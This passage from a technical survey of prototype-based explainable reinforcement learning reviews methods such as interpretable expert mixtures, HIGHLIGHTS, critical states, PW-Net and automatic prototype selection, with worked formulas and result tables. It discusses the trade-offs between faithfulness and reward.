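ProtoX does not establish whether the agent's own computation resembles the explanation. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, avoid this question by training an agent that acts through prototypes from the start. Its policy is a short list of "experts", each with one prototypical state and one action. In effect, each expert is a rule to take its action if the current state is close to its prototypical state.

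Several experts can apply at once, so the policy blends their actions. Expert i, with prototype sᵢ, has the strength

wᵢ = cᵢ exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²)

where s is the current state, cᵢ a learned weight and τ a fixed number that sets how quickly the strength fades with distance. If aᵢ is the expert's action, the policy's average action is

Σ wᵢaᵢ / (Σ wᵢ + 1)

and some random variation around it lets the agent explore. Suppose that two experts recommend turning a joint with forces of 1 and −0.5. With strengths of 3 and 1, the result is (3 − 0.5)/5 = 0.5. If the state is unlike either prototype and the strengths fall to 0.03 and 0.01, the result is only 0.02. The extra 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of doing nothing, which takes over in unfamiliar states. A reader can therefore tell when no prototype really applies, something that a list of nearest prototypes would conceal.

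The method measures distances between the states themselves, which in these experiments are short lists of numbers describing a simulated robot. It therefore avoids the opaque encoder that makes ProtoPNet's matches hard to interpret. But comparing states directly also restricts the method, because Akrour and colleagues expect ordinary distance to work badly on more complex inputs such as images.

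Prototypes must be states that the agent encountered, so they can't be adjusted in small steps. Training therefore alternates between adjusting the actions and weights by gradient descent and trying random swaps between current prototypes and recorded states. The swaps favour sets in which each state is close to exactly one prototype. This is measured by taking the closeness of the nearest prototype and subtracting the average closeness of the three nearest, where closeness is the exponential in the formula above. Values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, whereas three values of 0.9 give zero. A separate neural network estimates future rewards during training, but it is not used to choose actions afterwards.

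Akrour and colleagues compared the method with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms for training neural policies, on seven control tasks, with 25 runs of each. With the most prototypes tested (20 or 40, depending on the task), the method outperformed PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. With the fewest (5 or 10), it did worse than both algorithms on every task. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with ten prototypes and 378 parameters, compared with 6,544 for the neural network. A two-legged walker never learned to walk, even with 40 prototypes.

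The successful policies are unusually easy to follow. The policy for a one-legged hopping robot had ten prototypes, but only three mattered. The first pushed off, and the second turned the ankle right after take-off so that the foot was level for landing. The third handled the landing and was active for longest, because the robot spent most of its time in the air. To show both the situation that prompts each action and the action's consequences, Akrour and colleagues started the robot in the prototypical state and applied the associated action for five steps. However, they could not get the robot to walk by starting with so few prototypes, and had to discard the redundant ones by hand.

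Akrour and colleagues also tested whether the prototypes need to be real states. When gradient descent was free to move the prototypes, and training kept the agent exploring for longer, at least one of the two standard algorithms did better than their method in each of the four walking tasks. The prototypes also included robots with legs passing through their own bodies, and the researchers could no longer relate the individual experts to the movement as a whole. This is their own judgement, since they didn't ask other people to interpret the policies. It is still a practical reason to use recorded states, as Vamshi and Yang do when they select prototypes automatically.

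### Training with prototypes or explaining afterwards

Akrour and colleagues give two arguments against fitting an interpretable policy to an already trained agent. First, errors can accumulate. If an imitating car steers slightly too far to the right, its next view differs from anything the original car encountered, so it is more likely to make another mistake. The total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Second, a simple policy may need a different strategy. A robot limited to ten prototypes might be able to crawl but not run, and copying a runner would then not teach it to do either.

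Both arguments are strong against a policy that will replace the original agent, but weaker against ProtoX, which only makes predictions about states that the original agent reaches. Those predictions never affect the game, so ProtoX's errors can't accumulate, but this also means that its prototypes don't cause the agent's actions.

A policy trained with prototypes has no such gap, but its prototypes explain only that policy. Someone who already has a driving agent and wants to know why it left the road can't find out by training another agent that drives differently. The choice therefore depends on whether a black-box agent is already in use or the designers can build a new one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit one to an opaque policy. Its categories include rules, decision trees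 and programs but not prototypes, which are still a minor approach in this field.

### Comparing stretches of behaviour

A single state often doesn't show what the agent is in the middle of doing, so *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2026) compares stretches of behaviour. Its method builds on PW-Net, which compares single states with examples chosen by people. Unlike PW-Net, it selects its prototypes automatically.

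The method starts from a trained agent and records its encoder's output and its actions at every step. It cuts the recordings into overlapping windows, each 100 steps long for the racing car, and clusters the windows with k-means. Each cluster represents a scenario such as "driving straight". The window nearest the centre of a cluster becomes a prototype, so every prototype is a real piece of driving. To choose the number of clusters, the method uses dynamic time warping, a distance measure that lets one sequence stretch or shrink in time to fit another, so two turns taken at different speeds can still count as similar.

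A second, smaller encoder turns each window into one list of numbers. The policy uses ProtoPNet's formula to score how similar the latest window is to each prototype, then takes a weighted sum of the scores to get the action. It learns by imitating the original agent.

For the racing car, two clusters were enough, one for straight driving and one for turns. Dobravec and Žabkar report an error of 2.418, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two policies' actions over 100 steps and the car's three controls. The root-mean-square difference is therefore √(2.418/300), or about 0.09. That is 4.5% of the range for steering, which runs from −1 to 1, and 9% for acceleration and braking, which run from 0 to 1.

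This figure measures agreement with the original agent's controls, not how well the car drives. It could also hide errors where they matter most. A difference of 0.09 at every step gives the same total as a difference of 0.28 during ten steps of a bend and none elsewhere.

If the policy has only the two prototypes that the paper illustrates, all three controls depend on two similarity scores, and the small encoder has to express the exact steering angle through them. A slightly higher score for the "turn" prototype might then mean little more than "steer further", whether or not the window looks more like that turn.

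The second test uses a model of a real low-voltage electricity network in Slovenia. Seven customers have solar panels and batteries, and every 15 minutes the agent adjusts how much power they draw or supply. It has to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value while limiting interventions and losses. Each window covers one day, or 96 steps. The three clusters represent periods of low demand, ordinary daytime operation, and sunny periods in which solar power raises voltages. The table shows rewards over 20 simulated days.

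| Policy | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 221.80 | 12.60 | 201.00 |
| PW-Net | 220.67 | 17.89 | 185.80 |
| Temporal prototypes | 211.47 | 14.60 | 168.40 |

The temporal version retains about 95% of the original reward. With so few days, PW-Net's small shortfall could easily be chance, but the temporal version's ten-point loss is probably real. Its worst day is also much worse, which matters for an electricity network. Comparing whole stretches of time didn't improve control, so the argument for it depends on the explanations. Experts at Elektro Gorenjska, which operates the network and is one of the paper's two listed affiliations, confirmed that the explanations matched their understanding of typical conditions. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped the experts predict what the policy would do.

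Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge that their method doesn't select rare but critical states as prototypes. This is because clustering finds frequent patterns. A voltage surge that happens once in two years will be clustered with more ordinary days and is unlikely to be the window nearest the centre.

### Typical moments and important moments

Other methods look for critical moments, when the agent's choice of action can strongly affect the outcome. These methods also show people a handful of states, so their results are easily confused with prototypes. An ordinary left bend may be a good prototype because the racing car meets hundreds like it, but a small steering error there does little harm. The car may reach the last point where it can brake for a hairpin only once per lap, but its choice there can decide the race.

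Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure how much a choice matters with Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. The importance of a state s is

I(s) = (highest Q-value of any action) − (lowest Q-value of any action)

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator, keeps the most important states and shows each in a short clip with the steps before and after it. A state's importance is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. If Pac-Man is next to a ghost, with a Q-value of 300 for turning away and 20 for carrying on, the importance is 280. In an empty corridor with Q-values of 210 and 200, it is only 10, however often Pac-Man passes through. A second version replaces a clip only with one of a similar but more important state, so the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical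 escapes from ghosts.

In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two Pac-Man agents and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. Random clips mostly show common situations, so this is some evidence that important moments are better than common ones for judging skill. The experiment did not compare HIGHLIGHTS with prototypes, which are chosen more carefully than random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped further when the two agents were close in ability. Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right.

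Summaries of an agent's most important states can also mislead. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in those states and differ greatly elsewhere, so their summaries could make a weak agent look as good as a strong one. Amir and Amir add that a badly trained agent may have inaccurate Q-values and fail to pick out the states that people would consider important. HIGHLIGHTS is still in use, however, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a study of written summaries.

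Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. A state is critical if

(highest Q-value) − (average Q-value) > t

for some threshold t. Consider a state with five actions, four worth 10 and one worth −50. HIGHLIGHTS gives it an importance of 60, while the difference from the average is 12. If only one action is worth 10 and the other four are worth −50, HIGHLIGHTS still gives 60, but the difference from the average rises to 48. The second state is the one in which the agent really has to know what to do. Huang and colleagues also offer a definition that needs no Q-values, under which a state is critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly wherever the choice doesn't matter.

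In their driving experiment, they took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, grouped them into ten clusters by the output of the network's last hidden layer, and showed people the most critical state in each cluster. A prototype method could have used the same clusters but would have shown the most central state. Sixty participants saw two driving policies, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations, and decided when they would take control. Those who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy, while those who saw random states or a one-minute drive did not.

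People were worse at noticing what was missing. In an earlier experiment with 72 participants, Huang and colleagues put deliberate faults into sets of critical states for Pong. A wrong action sharply reduced people's stated trust in the policy, but a missing state did not. Prototypes probably have the same problem, because a viewer who sees 17 sensible states has no easy way to think of one that was left out.

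All these definitions rely on the agent's own estimates or preferences. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the risk of violating a safety requirement. A state is critical if some actions keep the risk below a set limit and others don't, and dangerous if none do. A hairpin bend would therefore be flagged even if the agent had never learned that it is risky.

None of these summaries explains an action by its resemblance to another case, so Saulières lists them separately from interpretable policies. They could still help find states that clustering leaves out. Dobravec and Žabkar suggest explicitly adding rare, safety-critical events to the prototypes, and a large gap between Q-values could identify candidates. Where the agent's estimates are wrong, a person would have to choose the events.

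## Prototypes defined by people

A person can choose the whole set of prototypes before training, rather than just adding a few rare events to an automatically chosen set. That person usually also decides which output each prototype supports. For example, an engineer might choose one frame of a left bend and one of a right bend, and specify that similarity to the first steers the car left and similarity to the second steers it right. These choices then stay fixed during training.

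### Official drawings

A few kinds of object already have a prototype designed by people. Each type of traffic sign, for example, has an official drawing, and the signs on the road are copies of it, some of them faded, tilted or badly lit. In *Prototypical Priors*, Jetley, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2015) built these drawings into a classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign. They list logos, flags and written characters as other suitable subjects, but acknowledge that most categories, such as chairs, have no unique prototype.

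An ordinary classifier learns the weights of its final layer. Jetley and colleagues set them in advance. They describe each drawing by 3,888 numbers that record the directions of the edges in each part of it, and scale these descriptions to the same length. The description of a drawing then serves as the final layer's weights for that sign, and training can't change it. The rest of the network learns to turn a photograph x into 3,888 numbers of its own, ψ(x), and the score for sign c is

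ψ(x) · φ(c)

where φ(c) is the description of the official drawing. Because all the descriptions have the same length, the sign with the highest score is always the one whose description is closest to ψ(x).

On traffic signs, the best network with fixed drawings was right 97.98% of the time, compared with 97.48% for the best network without them. The gain ranged from 0.26 to 1.38 percentage points across Jetley and colleagues' three training settings. On ten brand logos, the two networks were nearly equal, at 93.57% and 93.48%. Restricting the network to fixed drawings therefore helped only a little, but it didn't reduce accuracy.

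A user can also add a new sign without retraining the network, by putting the sign's drawing in the final layer. To test this, Jetley and colleagues left ten of the 43 signs out of training and then tested the network on telling those ten apart. Its accuracy was about 5.5 percentage points higher than that of an earlier method that represents a new sign as a mixture of known ones.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Prototyping-Encoder*, use the drawings as something for the network to reproduce. Their encoder turns a photograph of a sign into a list of numbers, and a decoder tries to redraw the official version from that list. Training minimises

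redrawing error + D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over encodings z for photograph x, p(z) is a standard bell-shaped distribution, and D measures how much the two distributions differ. The second term keeps the encodings from scattering, so similar signs end up near each other. After training, classification needs only the encoder, which encodes the photograph and all the official drawings. The photograph gets the class of the drawing with the nearest encoding.

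Kim and colleagues trained the network on 22 types of sign and tested it on the other 21, with all 43 drawings as possible answers. It was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the best competing method. Part of that lead comes from larger images and an added component that straightens the sign; without them, the network scored 69.5%. The drawings matter a great deal, because a network of the same design scored at most 22.2% when it learned to redraw the photograph instead of the official sign.

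Both papers aim at better recognition, and neither tests its prototypes as explanations. The drawings would be easy to understand as explanations, since nobody has to guess what the official drawing of a sign stands for, but "this is a stop sign because it resembles the stop sign" adds little to the label. The decoder of Kim and colleagues is somewhat more informative. When it redraws signs that were not in training, it tends to get the red circle or red triangle right and the symbol inside wrong, which indicates what information the encoding retained.

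### The Prototype-Wrapper Network

A concept such as a left bend has no standard example, so a person has to choose one. PW-Net, the method of Kenny and colleagues, starts from an agent that already performs well. It keeps the agent's encoder f unchanged and discards the final layer. A person then supplies a few prototypical states and a new weight matrix, W′. For the racing car, the code's description on Ecosyste.ms lists the prototypes as the common driving concepts "right turn", "left turn", "accelerate" and "brake".

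The wrapped agent acts in five steps:

1. The encoder turns the current state s into z = f(s).
2. For each prototype j of each action i, a separate transformation network hᵢⱼ turns z into a new list of numbers, zᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(z).
3. The same encoder and transformation network turn the prototypical state sᵢⱼ into the prototype vector, pᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(f(sᵢⱼ)).
4. ProtoPNet's formula converts the squared distance between zᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ into a similarity score.
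5. The value of action i is the sum of its prototypes' scores, each multiplied by its weight W′ᵢⱼ.

Because the prototypical states never change, the wrapped agent can run the third step just once and store the results. In a game with separate buttons, the agent presses the button with the highest value. For continuous controls such as steering, it uses the value as the control setting.

Each prototype has its own transformation network, which can pick out the part of the encoding that matters for that prototype. For example, a frame may resemble the left-bend prototype in the direction of the road and the braking prototype in the car's speed. A single distance in the original latent space would mix direction and speed. Borzillo and colleagues describe each transformation network as a single linear layer, but according to the code's description they are multilayer networks.

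The table lists which parts of the wrapped agent training can change.

| Part | What determines it | Does it change while PW-Net trains? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder f | The original agent's training | No |
| Prototypical states | A person | No |
| Weights W′ | A person | No |
| Similarity formula | PW-Net's designers | No |
| Transformation networks | Imitation of the original agent | Yes |
| Prototype vectors | The prototypical states, passed through the encoder and transformation networks | Yes |

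A person chooses the picture of the left bend, but training determines where that picture lies in the space where PW-Net measures distance and which other frames lie near it (last row).

Like ProtoX, PW-Net learns by imitation from recordings of the original agent. Gradient descent adjusts the transformation networks to reduce the difference between PW-Net's actions and the recorded ones. This training uses no rewards. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2023) reuse the design in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* and describe the training procedure in detail. Their version recomputes the prototype vectors in every round, because the transformation networks have changed, and stores the final vectors when training ends.

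### One steering decision

Suppose the engineer gives the left-bend prototype a weight of −1 for steering and the right-bend prototype a weight of +1. A new frame has a squared distance of 0.1 to the left-bend prototype and 4 to the right-bend prototype.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 0.1 | 2.40 | −1 | −2.40 |
| Right bend | 4 | 0.22 | +1 | +0.22 |

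Before rounding, the contributions add up to about −2.17. Steering has to lie between −1 and 1, so Borzillo and colleagues' own variant of PW-Net applies the function tanh to the sum, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and brings large ones close to −1 or 1. The result, tanh(−2.17), is about −0.97, which means steering hard left.

The table shows why the car steers left. The frame is close to the left-bend prototype, and its faint resemblance to the right-bend prototype offsets this only slightly. The reader can also calculate how the steering would change at a different distance. If the squared distance to the left-bend prototype were 1, that prototype's score would be 0.69, the sum −0.47 and the steering −0.44, a moderate left.

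The separate contributions give information that the action doesn't. If the frame is at a squared distance of 0.1 from both prototypes, it closely resembles both, and their contributions of −2.40 and +2.40 cancel out. If it is at a squared distance of 100 from both, it resembles neither, and the contributions are only −0.01 and +0.01. The car goes straight in both cases, so an engineer who sees only the steering, or only the picture of the nearest prototype, can't tell them apart.

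The same arithmetic limits which left bend the engineer can sensibly choose. In the prototype's own frame the distance is zero, so with ε = 0.0001 the score is 9.21. Unless the right-bend score is almost as high, the car steers fully left there, whatever the original agent did. Suppose the engineer chose an ordinary bend, where the original agent steered only −0.4. A weight of −0.046 would correct the steering in that frame, because tanh(−0.046 × 9.21) is about −0.4. But 9.21 is the highest possible score, so the car could then never steer left harder than −0.4. With one prototype for each direction, the left-bend prototype therefore has to be close to the sharpest left turn the car will need, which makes it more an extreme case than the typical case Rosch had in mind.

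### Rewards compared with the original agent

A wrapped agent drives the car itself, so its small errors can accumulate, as Akrour and colleagues warned. The reward it earns in the game is a direct test of whether they do. The table compares PW-Net with the black-box agents in the four environments of the original paper. Vamshi and Yang measured everything in the table again except PW-Net's rewards for Car Racing and Pong. For those, they kept the figures Kenny and colleagues reported because they could not faithfully reproduce prototypes chosen by people.

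| Environment | What the agent receives | PW-Net | Original agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | Pixels | 220.72 ± 0.34 | 219.56 ± 0.85 |
| Pong | Pixels | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 12.07 ± 0.39 |
| Lunar Lander | List of numbers | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 214.75 ± 1.08 |
| Bipedal Walker | List of numbers | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 312.32 ± 0.21 |

Kenny and colleagues conclude that PW-Net doesn't make performance worse. That is fair for three of the environments, where the differences are at most about 1%. In Pong, where the reward is points won minus points lost, the wrapped agent wins by 1.35 points less. This difference is large compared with the spreads, so it is probably real, though the wrapped agent still wins comfortably.

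Borzillo and colleagues compare PW-Net with the same kind of agents and get a similar result for the car, where PW-Net scores 218.57 and the original agent 218.41. Their Pong result for PW-Net is identical to the original paper's, including the spread, so it is probably the same measurement and not a second confirmation.

The paper also reports how closely PW-Net matches the original agent. In Pong, PW-Net chooses the same action as the original 88.9% of the time. For the car, the mean squared difference between the two agents' actions is 0.06. If that is an average over the three controls, a typical difference is √0.06, or about 0.24, which is noticeable on a steering scale from −1 to 1. So the wrapped car earns an equal reward and gets round the track just as well, but it doesn't always make the same movements as the car it imitates.

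### States that are not pictures

An engineer can recognise a left bend in recorded frames of a race. In Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, each state is a list of physical quantities, and hardly anyone could pick out a typical one by reading the numbers. For such environments, Vamshi and Yang define an idealised action, in which one control is at 1 or −1 and all the others are at 0, and take the recorded state whose action is closest to it as the prototype. They attribute this approach to Kenny and colleagues, although another passage in their paper describes it as using the average of each class.

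The walker has four motors, so one idealised action is (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose that the agent's recordings contain these two actions:

- (0.9, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2), at a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.30
- (0.5, 0.1, 0, −0.1), at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.27

The second is closer, so its state becomes the prototype for a strong push with the first motor, even though the agent pushed at only half strength. A walking robot rarely uses one joint alone, so the closest match to an idealised action can easily come from an unusual moment.

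These prototypes are human-defined in a weaker sense than the left-bend prototype, because a person specified the action but never looked at the situation. An explanation based on them amounts to "the first motor pushes because this state is like one in which the first motor pushed", and someone still has to find out what the two states have in common.

This difficulty does not arise when the input is a short enough list of numbers, because a person can describe the situation directly. The agent of Xiong and colleagues manages a solar power plant that can store energy in a battery or as hydrogen. Every hour it receives the electricity price, the solar output, the battery's charge, the hydrogen level and which hydrogen equipment is running. It then decides how much to charge or discharge the battery, how much hydrogen to make, and how much to turn back into electricity.

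Xiong and colleagues designed four prototypical states from common sense about the energy market. The prototype for charging the battery has a low price, plenty of sun and an empty battery. The one for discharging has a high price, little sun and a full battery. With hand-set weights of 1 and −1, the power going into the battery is

(similarity to the charging state) − (similarity to the discharging state)

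A plant operator can check this rule without knowing anything about neural networks. The rewards were more mixed than in the games.

| Storage | Does the reward include running costs? | Prototype policy | Original agent | Mean squared difference in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and hydrogen | Yes | 7.43 ± 3.25 | 12.42 | 4.92 |
| Battery and hydrogen | No | 23.63 ± 1.01 | 24.44 | 4.97 |
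| Battery only | Yes | 15.69 ± 0.78 | 14.70 | 3.17 |
| Hydrogen only | Yes | 7.48 ± 0.67 | 7.66 | 0.13 |

In the first row, the most realistic version of the full plant, the prototype policy loses 40% of the reward. In the second, it loses only 3%, although it departs from the original agent's actions about as much. A likely reason is that small deviations from the original agent do little harm when only sales count, but lose money when every unnecessary switch adds costs, such as battery wear and starting and stopping the hydrogen equipment. Four sensible prototypes may therefore be enough to decide when to buy and sell, but not to keep costs down.

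### The case for choosing by hand

Kenny and colleagues want an agent that is "forced to use human-friendly prototypes in its decisions". They argue that explanations should consist of things the user already understands, and that the surest way to ensure this is to put those things into the model. People have to interpret a learned prototype after training, and they can get it wrong, as with the spotted catbird's green plumage. With PW-Net, the designers know before training what each prototype is supposed to mean.

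Choosing prototypes by hand also keeps their number small. The racing car has only four, so a user can learn the pictures in a minute and then recognise them in every explanation. Hand-chosen prototypes stay the same from one training run to the next, unlike learned ones.

The prototypes can also be suited to the explanations' readers. Car passengers think about turning, braking and speeding up, while a power plant operator thinks about prices and battery charge. Xiong and colleagues see the main benefit as connecting the agent's decisions to ones a person would find obvious. For example, when the agent charges the battery, the operator learns that the situation resembles one in which anyone would charge it.

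Xiong and colleagues set the weights by hand because training could attach one prototype to several undesirable actions. The left-bend frame, for example, might also contribute to acceleration and braking, and its name would no longer describe its role. Fixing the weights also prevents the contradictory weights that training can give to duplicate prototypes.

These are good reasons to expect readable explanations, and in a user study Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net helped people judge when to trust the agent. The same reasons are weaker evidence that the explanations are true, because the person who names a prototype does not control how the encoder represents it.

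### Distinctions the agent does not draw

Suppose the engineer defines two prototypes for braking, one in front of a sharp bend and one in front of an obstacle, which a person would see as different reasons to brake. But if the original agent learned to drive on an empty track, its encoder may not have learned to represent obstacles and might give both frames the same encoding. PW-Net freezes the encoder, so no transformation network could then recover the difference.

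The explanations might show the engineer two reasons when the agent has only one. Each prototype has its own transformation network, and the two networks start from different random values, so they can give the same new frame different scores. The explanation might be "because of an obstacle" one time and "because of a bend" another, but the difference would come from the networks, not the road.

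A related problem can affect even a single pair of prototypes. PW-Net learns only to reproduce actions, so a frame can count as similar to the left bend only because the original agent steers left in it. The original agent computes its steering as a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoding, plus a constant. Even a linear transformation network can compute that sum and could ignore everything else in the encoding.

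Suppose both transformation networks output twice the original agent's steering value, and the original agent steers −1 at the left-bend prototype and +1 at the right-bend one. If the original agent steers −0.5 in a new frame, the squared distances are 1 and 9, the scores are 0.69 and 0.11, and the wrapped agent steers tanh(−0.59) ≈ −0.53. For original values of −0.25 and −0.75, it steers about −0.22 and −0.91. This crude wrapper follows the original agent fairly closely, but its similarity scores contain no information about bends. A frame of the car skidding across the grass would match the left-bend prototype perfectly if the original agent steered −1 there.

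Trained PW-Nets don't necessarily work this way. Their transformation networks can keep much more of the encoding, and may need to in order to imitate the agent well. But a PW-Net could work this way and still achieve high rewards and high fidelity, just as a bird classifier could use car prototypes and still be highly accurate.

The opposite mismatch can occur when the agent draws distinctions that nobody has named. For example, an agent might brake earlier on one type of bend because it has learned that the car tends to slide there. With a single braking prototype, PW-Net can only show this as a slightly higher similarity to the same picture, so the explanation leaves out the sliding. If the prototypes can't express a distinction at all, the wrapped agent imitates the original less well. This may have contributed to the lost points in Pong and the lost revenue in the power plant, although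 neither experiment shows whether the choice of prototypes was the cause.

Human-defined prototypes can be partly defended if the wrapped agent replaces the original, because the wrapped agent does act on its similarity scores. An engineer who wants a car that follows a short list of understandable considerations may not care how the original car decided. This answers the complaint about unnamed distinctions, since leaving them out becomes a design choice. It doesn't resolve the problems with the two braking prototypes or the skidding car, because there the names misdescribe the wrapped agent's own computation.

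An engineer can test for such errors by listing the recorded frames that score highest against each prototype. If the frames closest to "left bend" all show left bends, the name is probably accurate. If they include skids and corrections on a straight road, the prototype represents the action of steering left and should be named "steering left" in the explanation.

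## Trade-offs between learned and human-defined prototypes

If the frames closest to the "left bend" prototype show skids, the engineer can look for a better frame or let an algorithm choose one. Two variants of PW-Net need no hand-picked examples, and both earn at least about as much reward as PW-Net. It is harder to establish whether their prototypes explain the agent equally well.

### Learning a shared pool

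Borzillo and colleagues developed Shared-PW-Net, which keeps PW-Net's frozen encoder but learns the prototypes and the final weights. All prototypes share one transformation network. Each action has two or three slots, filled from a common pool of prototypes as in ProtoPool. The assignment is soft at first and becomes almost all-or-nothing over 30 passes through the data. After the first ten passes, the method applies prototype projection every second pass.

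The method initialises the prototypes by clustering. For steering, it collects the recorded states in which the original agent steered harder than average and uses k-means to divide them into two clusters, one for each steering slot. It does the same for acceleration and braking, and the six cluster centres become the initial prototypes for a pool of six. A smaller pool gets only the first centres on the list, so a pool of four may start without any example of one control.

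The table compares Shared-PW-Net with PW-Net and with two simpler variants that learn their prototypes jointly with the rest of the wrapper.

| Model | Car Racing: reward | Car Racing: mean squared difference from original agent | Pong: reward | Pong: same action as original agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 ± 0.41 | 0.44 | 13.03 ± 0.74 | 88.1% |
| PW-Net | 218.57 ± 0.08 | 0.06 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 88.9% |
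| Jointly learned, projection only at the end | 112.05 ± 0.30 | 343.80 | 8.85 ± 1.69 | 84.8% |
| Jointly learned, regular projection | 111.97 ± 0.35 | 2.88 | 9.97 ± 0.84 | 81.7% |
| Original agent | 218.41 ± 3.00 | – | 11.94 ± 0.16 | – |

In Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net drives as well as the original agent and earns the same reward as PW-Net, but it imitates the agent much less closely than PW-Net does. If its squared error of 0.44 is an average over the three controls, its actions typically differ from the agent's by √0.44, or about 0.66, compared with 0.24 for PW-Net. On the steering scale, 0.66 is a third of the range. Shared-PW-Net can still earn the same reward because the reward is for getting round the track quickly, and there are many ways to do that. For example, a car that brakes before a bend may get through it as fast as one that only lifts off the accelerator.

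Some of this error may be harmless. With steering between −1 and 1 and the other controls between 0 and 1, the average squared difference can't exceed (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, so the figure of 343.80 must include outputs outside the permitted range. Shared-PW-Net limits its steering, but its outputs for acceleration and braking have no upper limit. If it outputs 2 for acceleration and the original agent outputs 1, the difference would count as an error even if the simulator treated both as full throttle.

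The worse imitation matters little if the wrapper replaces the original agent, because the designers then need only equal reward. PW-Net is the better choice for explaining why the original agent braked. Equal reward on ordinary tracks is also weak evidence of equal performance on unusual ones, where the two cars could fail in different places.

In Pong, reward and imitation can also diverge in the other direction. Shared-PW-Net and PW-Net agree with the original agent almost equally often, but Shared-PW-Net's winning margin is 1.1 points larger than the original's and PW-Net's is 1.2 points smaller. The effect on reward evidently depends on which moves differ. Part of Shared-PW-Net's lead may be luck, because its reward of 13.03 is the highest of eight configurations, the lowest of which earned 11.84.

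Borzillo and colleagues attribute much of the performance to initializing the prototypes by clustering. In Car Racing, clustering mainly prevents bad results. With four prototypes, it raises the reward from 211.48 under random initialization to 219.20, but with six prototypes and two slots per action, it raises the reward only from 219.05 to 219.35. In Pong, random initialization gives a higher reward in two of the four configurations.

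### Finding prototypes before training the wrapper

Vamshi and Yang attribute the poor results of joint learning to trying to do two things at once. Their method finds the prototypes first and then trains the wrapper.

The first stage sorts recorded states into classes by action. In Pong, each button is a class. With continuous controls, the control with the largest absolute value determines a state's class. Car Racing has separate classes for left and right, but for the two-legged walker, forward and backward pushes of the same motor fall into one class because the absolute value removes the direction.

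A small network then maps each state's encoding, usually about 100 numbers, to a list of 50 numbers. Each class has a vector of the same length, called a proxy, which training adjusts together with the network. One of the two training costs, the proxy-anchor loss, pulls states towards the proxy of their own class and pushes them away from the others. For one class it is essentially

log(1 + Σ exp(α(d − ε))) + log(1 + Σ exp(−α(d − ε)))

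where d is a state's distance from the proxy. The first sum covers the states of the class and the second covers all other states. The formula in the paper has the opposite signs, which would push each class away from its own proxy. This is presumably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the effect given here.

The constant α controls how strongly training concentrates on badly placed states. If α is 10 and ε is 0.1, two states of the class at distances of 0.5 and 0.2 from the proxy add exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(1) ≈ 2.7 to the first sum. The farther state therefore has about twenty times as much influence on the next adjustment.

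The other cost, the manifold loss, is meant to preserve the shape of the agent's latent space. It rests on the assumption that the encodings lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. Around a given state, the method fits a flat three-dimensional patch to the neighbouring encodings, and adds further neighbours only if the patch still represents all of them well. For another state, it measures the distance o from the patch and the distance p along it. With typical settings from the paper, the similarity of the two states is

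1/(1 + o²)⁴ × 1/√(1 + p)

averaged over both directions, and the network should place them at a distance of 2 × (1 − similarity). If two states are one unit apart along the surface, their similarity is 0.71 and the target distance is 0.59. If they are one unit apart but the gap leads off the surface, the similarity is only 0.06 and the target distance is 1.88. Ideally, successive moments in the same bend therefore stay together, while a different situation that happens to have a nearby encoding moves away.

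After training, the recorded state nearest to a moving average of each class's proxy becomes the prototype for that class. The method uses the average because it fluctuates less than the proxy itself. In the second stage, these states replace the hand-picked ones in PW-Net, and training updates only the transformation networks.

| Environment | Automatic prototypes | PW-Net | Original agent | Jointly learned | k-means |
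|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.91 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 | 219.56 ± 0.85 | −10.23 ± 2.20 | −1.56 ± 0.81 |
| Pong | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 12.07 ± 0.39 | 8.64 ± 1.27 | −19.47 ± 2.49 |
| Lunar Lander | 218.01 ± 1.47 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 214.75 ± 1.08 | 131.01 ± 89.52 | −423.41 ± 97.85 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.10 ± 0.17 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 312.32 ± 0.21 | 197.85 ± 52.19 | −105.68 ± 0.54 |
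| Humanoid Standup | 75,113 ± 840 | 74,980 ± 817 | 74,931 ± 838 | – | – |
| Acrobot | −83.12 ± 2.39 | −84.67 ± 2.42 | −85.54 ± 3.37 | – | – |

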